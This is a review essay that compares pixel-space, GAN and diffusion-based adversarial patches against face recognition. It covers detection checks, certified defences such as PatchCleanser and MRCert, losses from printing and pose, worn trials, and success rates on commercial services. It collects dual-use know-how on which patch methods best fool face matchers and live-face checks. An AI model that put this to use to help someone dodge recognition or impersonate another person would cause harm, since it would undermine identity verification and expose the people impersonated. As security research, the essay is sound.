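Forensic examiners work on stored images and may have an untouched copy for comparison. In January 2026, *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches*, by Sayyafzadeh, Chi and Bernadin, tested whether such comparisons expose face patches that a diffusion model has refined. Their method takes one gradient step to make adversarial noise in pixel space, uses a diffusion model to make the noise look smoother, then blurs it and blends it into a celebrity photograph. The patch is therefore a mixture of the pixel-space and diffusion-based kinds. The attack succeeded in 81.11% of trials.

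The study uses several checks to detect the patch. One computes four perceptual hashes, short strings of bits that change little between similar-looking images, and flags a suspect copy if any hash differs from the original's by more than five bits. Others compare segments, colours and the activations of an image network. The study gives a detection rate only for structural similarity (SSIM), with an alarm threshold of 0.98. All 500 patched images scored between 0.9354 and 0.9579, and all were flagged. The text describes the scores as above the threshold, but the table of scores and the detection rate make sense only if the scores were below it.

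The 100% rate is less impressive than it sounds, because SSIM falls with any visible change and the study reports no false-alarm rate on harmless edits such as cropping or recompression. Its transfer tests also include patches that the threshold would miss. Of ten average scores for different groups and patch positions, four lie between 0.9801 and 0.9827, and the attack succeeded in all four. The hashes might have caught these patches, but the study does not report how often they did.

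The checks also need the same photograph without the patch, which a door camera doesn't have. An enrolled photograph would differ in pose, lighting and background, so SSIM would be low whether or not the person wore a patch. The study doesn't run the same checks on unrefined noise patches, so it cannot show whether the diffusion step made detection harder.

### Why a certificate ignores the patch's content

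In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found that simple attacks with full access to the model easily broke most defences that clean up the picture first. They responded with the first certified defence against patches. A certificate for a photograph covers every picture made by replacing the pixels in a permitted region, such as any square of up to 32 by 32 pixels, with any pattern. It therefore holds whether the patch is speckle from pixel-space search or a strip of skin generated by StyleGAN.

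PatchCleanser, a 2022 method by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, obtains such a guarantee by covering parts of the picture. It uses a set of masks large enough that at least one of them hides the patch completely, wherever it is. Suppose three masks cover a face's forehead, eyes and mouth, and Anna wears a patch on her mouth:

| Covered | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| nothing | Boris |
| forehead | Boris |
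| eyes | Clara |
| mouth | Anna |
| eyes and forehead | Clara |
| eyes and mouth | Anna |
| mouth and forehead | Anna |

Covering the eyes changes the answer to Clara, and covering the mouth changes it to Anna. The defence tests each answer by adding every other mask. It rejects Clara because covering the mouth as well gives Anna. It returns Anna because that answer stays the same whatever else the defence covers.

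The proof extends this to any pattern. Once a mask hides the patch, the picture is identical to Anna's unpatched photograph with the same mask, so the pattern cannot affect the answer. If the model recognises Anna in the unpatched photograph whichever two masks are applied, a wrong name always fails when the defence adds the mask that hides the patch, and the right name always passes. Only the size and shape of the permitted region matter, because they determine how much the masks must hide.

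The guarantee covers patches only up to the certified size. In the 100-person test by Liu, Shen and colleagues, PatchCleanser correctly identified 0.44% of faces under respirators and 5.18% under glasses. Glasses frames cover little of the image but stretch across the face, so a compact mask that hides them must cover a much larger area. When a patch exceeds the certified size, its content can again affect the result, and no study reviewed here compares pixel-space with latent-space patches in that case.

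PatchCleanser's certificate applies to the clean photograph, but a system in use receives only a photograph that may already carry a patch. When PatchCleanser checks that photograph in the example, the unmasked answer is Boris and the masked answers disagree with it, so the defence returns the right name but can't certify it. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding up to four masks. It certifies the answer if, after some first mask, no further three masks change it. The extra masks allow for a second patch that an attacker might have added to the one already there.

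The cost shows in tests on ImageNet, where the pictures are 224 pixels wide. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and the last column gives the share of pictures whose correct answer MRCert could still certify after any single patch:

| Patch | Share of picture | PatchCURE, certified | MRCert, certified | MRCert, certified once patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 0.5% | 63.5% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
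| 32 × 32 pixels | 2% | 53.4% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Without a patch, both defences answered correctly on about 81% of pictures. When the researchers attacked 500 pictures, MRCert correctly certified 35.1% of those on which the smaller patch had succeeded and 24.8% of those on which the larger patch had succeeded, while PatchCURE certified none.

None of the studies discussed here reports results for PatchCleanser or MRCert on open-set face matching, and MRCert's experiments contain no faces. In principle the proof still applies, since accepting or rejecting a match with one enrolled photograph is a choice between two labels. The guarantee would require a genuine visitor to match, and a stranger not to match, under every combination of masks. Eyeglass frames cover 6.5% of a face picture, more than three times the share covered by the largest patch in MRCert's tests. Masks big enough to hide them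 would remove most of the eye region, which recognition models rely on heavily.

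## Do the results hold for printed patches and commercial services?

Most of the success rates above come from digitally edited photographs. A patch that somebody wears must also be printed and then photographed, which the 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues calls a "virtual-to-real-to-virtual" process. Each step loses part of the pattern, and the search that designed the patch used at best a rough simulation of that loss.

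### What printing, pose and light do to a pattern

Printing shifts a patch's colours. In *We Can Always Catch You* (2021), a study of patches aimed at object detectors, printed patches were on average 30 brightness levels (out of 255) darker than their digital versions. Printing and photographing the patches also removed their finest texture, and one patch that worked digitally failed when printed.

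Fine detail suffers because a camera pixel records the average of everything that falls on it. Suppose that each camera pixel covers two neighbouring pixels of the design:

| Design | Pixels | What the camera records |
|---|---|---|
| Fine stripes | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Two halves | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

The stripes turn plain grey, while the halves remain distinct. If the wearer moves slightly and the camera's pixels fall one place further along, the halves become 1, 0.5, 0, which still runs from bright to dark. A pixel-space search without a smoothness penalty does not favour halves over stripes. A patch from a face generator is mostly broad shapes such as brows and eyelids, so blur should weaken it less. Wrong colours affect both kinds of patch.

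According to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), a sticker worn on the face bends to fit it, sits in a slightly different place each time, and moves with the wearer's expression. Turning the head by 15 degrees narrows a flat frame 60 pixels wide by about two pixels, which is enough to misalign one-pixel stripes but hardly affects a shape ten pixels wide.

Simulations imitate changes of angle better than changes of light. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) compared real changes to a scene with digital simulations of them, using a patch that stops an object detector from finding things. Changes of angle and size had similar effects in both settings. But the detector's average precision was 0.4 under a real coloured lamp and 0.14 under a simulation of the same light, so the simulation greatly exaggerated the patch's effect. Very bright light made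 the patch ineffective, because areas of different brightness all reached the camera's maximum value and became indistinguishable.

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how much of a patch's effect is lost when it is printed and photographed, using five objects and two detectors. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with the same patch printed, a loss of more than three quarters of the effect. They attribute this to printed colours and camera noise. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) attributes most of the loss to the camera's processing, pixelation and compression, because patches performed worse in photographs even when the printouts were faithful.

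The figures from Biton and colleagues fit a mixture of both causes. Two photographs of an unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart, differed in 78% of their pixels. The largest difference between them averaged 75 levels, compared with 221 between a digital patch and a photograph of its printed copy.

One of their examples goes against the expectation that generated patches keep more of their effect when printed. A patch made with a generative model cut a detector's confidence in a cup from 1.0 to 0.4 digitally, but the printed version left it at 1.0. A pixel-space patch lowered the same detector's confidence in a cup to 0.69 digitally and 0.85 in print, so it kept about half of its effect. A single cup is weak evidence, and none of these printing studies repeats the comparison on faces.

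### Turning heads in a simulator

Volunteers never repeat a pose exactly, which makes tests of worn patches hard to compare. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, therefore built a simulator that reconstructs a three-dimensional face from one photograph, puts the patch on it and renders it from different angles and under different lighting. They tested 200 faces in 188 pictures each. The head tilted or turned by up to 15 degrees and the light moved from side to side, and 108 of each face's pictures combined changes in tilt, turn and lighting.

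They also used the simulator to design patches. Their method, Face3DAdv, optimises a patch over many simulated views, and it comes in two versions. One adjusts the patch's colours, and the other adjusts a StyleGAN code, as GenAP does. EoT, the pixel-space baseline, averages over flat transformations of the picture. These are the impersonation rates on LFW for eyeglass-shaped patches that the researchers optimised on CosFace:

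| Method | ArcFace, head tilted | ArcFace, head turned | ArcFace, light moved | ArcFace, all three | CosFace (surrogate), all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoT (pixel) | 21.71% | 27.77% | 28.38% | 14.20% | 59.71% |
| GenAP (latent) | 28.74% | 37.67% | 40.38% | 20.95% | 48.34% |
| Face3DAdv (pixel) | 23.23% | 28.90% | 30.71% | 15.18% | 71.03% |
| Face3DAdv (latent) | 40.06% | 51.40% | 54.00% | 31.30% | 72.15% |

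Combining the changes weakened every method, including on the surrogate itself. GenAP lost more than EoT there, although it transferred better.

The two versions of Face3DAdv allow a nearly fair comparison of pixel-space and latent-space search because they share the patch region, surrogates, objective and simulated views. With all three changes combined, their success rates on the surrogate never differed by more than about three points. On other models, the latent-space version succeeded 1.4 to 2.8 times as often in all 48 comparisons across two photo collections. It also did better with FaceNet as the surrogate, where GenAP had done worse than pixel-space search in the 2021 impersonation tests.

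Some differences between the versions remain. Yang and colleagues capped colour changes in the pixel version at 40 levels, the limit at which patches had transferred best for Xiao and colleagues. The simulator's faces come from a generator built on StyleGAN, so a StyleGAN patch may match them better than it would match real skin. The result is strong evidence about pose and lighting, but it shows little about how printing affects either kind of patch because the simulator leaves printing out.

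### Tests with people wearing patches

Few tests of worn patches compare pixel-space and latent-space search. Wang and colleagues' survey cites 26 attacks tested in laboratories, where researchers control the light and the camera, and only four tested on complete systems in uncontrolled conditions. The survey labels all four as pixel-space attacks, but the most effective version of one, the 2023 textured-mesh method, searches the coefficients of a face model.

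The GenAP paper has one of the few direct comparisons. Xiao and colleagues asked one volunteer to wear eyeglass frames that they had optimised on ArcFace to impersonate three people, and took 100 frames from a frontal video for each. The pixel-space frames came from the version of the search that starts with the target's photograph. The table gives the average cosine similarity to the target, multiplied by 100:

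| Tested on | Target | Pixel space | GenAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | 1 | 16.8 | 27.2 |
| CosFace | 2 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| CosFace | 3 | 4.1 | 12.0 |
| FaceNet | 1 | 23.3 | 22.8 |
| FaceNet | 2 | −3.9 | 24.6 |
| FaceNet | 3 | 32.2 | 33.4 |

GenAP was ahead for all three targets on CosFace. On FaceNet it was far ahead for one target and level for the other two, so its higher average there depends on that one target. The similarities varied by only one to three points from frame to frame, but that is the variation within one man's video. Another wearer or another printed copy of the eyeglass frames could shift the results by much more.

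Xiao and colleagues report no success rate for this test, and the similarities are low. The highest on FaceNet is 0.33, below 0.45, the cosine similarity equivalent to FaceNet's example threshold. They also don't report the volunteer's similarity to each target without the frames, so how much either patch increased it is unknown.

Yang and colleagues did report success rates. Five volunteers each wore eyeglass patches meant to impersonate one person from LFW, and copied set poses and lighting in front of a camera. The target model was CosFace:

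| Method | Head tilted | Head turned | Light moved | Passed a live-face check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAP | 42.43% | 53.50% | 57.70% | 5.11% |
| Face3DAdv | 64.62% | 69.37% | 72.40% | 85.52% |

The methods rank in the same order on real faces as in the simulator, which supports using the simulator to rank them. The paper does not state which surrogate model the researchers used for the worn patches, but it was probably CosFace, because the success rates are well above any that transferred to CosFace in the LFW simulations. If so, success rates were 23 to 29 points lower on real faces than in the simulator for Face3DAdv and 27 to 41 points lower for GenAP. The worn test compared GenAP only with another method from the same team and included no pixel-space patch, so it does not show how much a latent space helps on a real face.

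The last column concerns a commercial live-face check, which decides whether the camera is looking at a living person rather than a photograph or a mask. GenAP's patches fooled the recognition model about half the time but passed this check only about one time in twenty, so a system that required both would have rejected nearly all of them. Yang and colleagues attribute Face3DAdv's much higher pass rate to the fact that it hardly changes apparent depth. Since GenAP also uses a latent space, the search space alone cannot explain the gap.

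The best-documented worn trials of a recent dodging patch involve no generative model. Kaznacheev and colleagues filmed ten people wearing GaP, their greyscale forehead pattern, for a minute indoors and a minute outdoors as they walked towards a camera. They added ten reference photographs of each person to a database of strangers and counted the video frames that the model matched to the wrong person:

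| Database | Setting | ArcFace (surrogate) | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | indoors | 63.4% | 92.0% |
| LFW | outdoors | 65.5% | 96.0% |
| CelebA | indoors | 66.6% | 99.1% |
| CelebA | outdoors | 71.6% | 99.4% |

Daylight did not weaken the patch, although the paper's list of limitations contradicts this by describing the trials as indoor only. Kaznacheev and colleagues report no worn trial with a bare forehead or a plain rectangle for comparison, and unoptimised patches had easily disrupted FaceNet in their digital tests. The ArcFace figures are therefore more informative, but they count misidentified frames rather than people. If a system kept one picture a second, a misidentification rate of 65% would leave about 20 correct matches in a minute, which could be enough to identify the wearer.

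In March 2026, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested dodging patches on a commercial face recognition camera whose model they could not inspect. They avoided printing by showing the patches on a screen held near the mouth. They optimised their own patches in pixel space on three open models. Five volunteers tried five patches from each method, five times each, which makes 125 trials per method:

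| Method | Wearers not recognised as themselves |
|---|---|
| Three earlier attacks | 24%, 24% and 28% |
| New method | 48% |
| New method with a smoothness penalty | 56% |

The new method worked about twice as often as the earlier ones, and the camera was at least as confident that a face was present. Two of the earlier attacks were designed for physical objects, so showing them on a screen may have put them at a disadvantage. The version with the smoothness penalty did better than the one without it, although Leonenkova and colleagues had expected the opposite because a screen does not need printable patterns. The difference was ten trials out of 125, which could be chance.

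In the study, pixel-space dodging patches transferred to a deployed camera about half the time. None of the methods searches a latent space, and the study did not test the manufacturer's own defences.

### Commercial services

Tests on online recognition services are cheaper, because researchers can upload edited pictures and read the similarity score. Xiao and colleagues tested two services in 2021, called A and B here, with the same 400 pairs of CelebA-HQ photographs for each aim that they used on open models. These are the results for eyeglass patches optimised on ArcFace:

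| Patch | Impersonation, A | Impersonation, B | Dodging, A | Dodging, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip of the target's face, no search | 24.25% | 9.00% | – | – |
| Pixel space, starting from the wearer | 19.00% | 6.50% | 16.25% | 73.50% |
| Pixel space, starting from the target | 25.25% | 7.50% | – | – |
| GenAP | 34.25% | 17.00% | 79.75% | 99.00% |

GenAP raised the impersonation rate from 19% to 34% on service A and from 6.5% to 17% on service B. Part of that gain comes from the choice of baseline. Against the better pixel-space version, GenAP's lead on service A falls from 15 points to 9, and pasting in the target's eye region did almost as well as that version. On the everyday photographs of LFW, GenAP beat pasting by 3.5 points on service A, which could be chance, and by 7.5 points on service B. The gains in dodging are much larger, but those tests also lacked a control with a stranger's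 eyes.

The choice of surrogate model mattered as much as the search space. When Xiao and colleagues optimised on FaceNet, GenAP's impersonation rate on CelebA-HQ fell to 12.5% on service A and 6% on service B, lower than the rate for pasting on both services.

SAP-DIFF, the diffusion-based method of 2025, shows the same dependence more strongly. Wang and colleagues tested its mask patches on services A and B and on a third, C:

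| Optimised on | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet alone | 3.5% | 0% | 6% |
| FaceNet, ArcFace and CosFace together | 75.5% | 5.5% | 19.5% |

The patches had succeeded at least 93% of the time on each open model when the search used that model's own responses. Using three surrogates instead of one raised the success rate by 72 percentage points on service A but only 5.5 on service B. Wang and colleagues suggest that service A's model may resemble the open ones. They did not run a pixel-space search on the same three surrogates, so the 75.5% cannot be attributed to the diffusion model. The paper does not give the number of pairs for this test, but it was not the 500 used in the main experiments, because 3.5% of 500 is not a whole number.

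Results on commercial services are also hard to compare across years. With FaceNet as the only surrogate, GenAP reached 12.5% on service A and 6% on service B in 2021, while SAP-DIFF reached 3.5% and 0% four years later. SAP-DIFF may transfer worse, a mask may be a worse region than the eyes, or the companies may have replaced their models in between. An outsider cannot tell which, and cannot rerun the 2021 test on the 2021 models.

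Thresholds add another uncertainty. On service B, the same method achieved 99% dodging and 17% impersonation. A strict threshold would produce this combination, so service B's model may be no more robust than service A's. Leonenkova and colleagues did not choose a threshold for service A. They instead reported the similarity between patched and clean photographs, which was 0.755 and 0.777 for their two versions and 0.784 to 0.804 for the earlier attacks. Whether any of these scores counts as a successful dodge depends on the threshold the customer sets.

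Uploading an edited picture also skips the camera and any live-face check, and neither GenAP's nor SAP-DIFF's test on these services included such a check. GenAP's 5.11% pass rate suggests that including one could completely change the result for flat patches. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of methods for hiding a person's identity, lists detection by live-face checks and weaker results on commercial systems as the main limits of flat accessories. However, the survey also reports that the textured-mesh method of 2023 passed four commercial live-face checks in physical tests.
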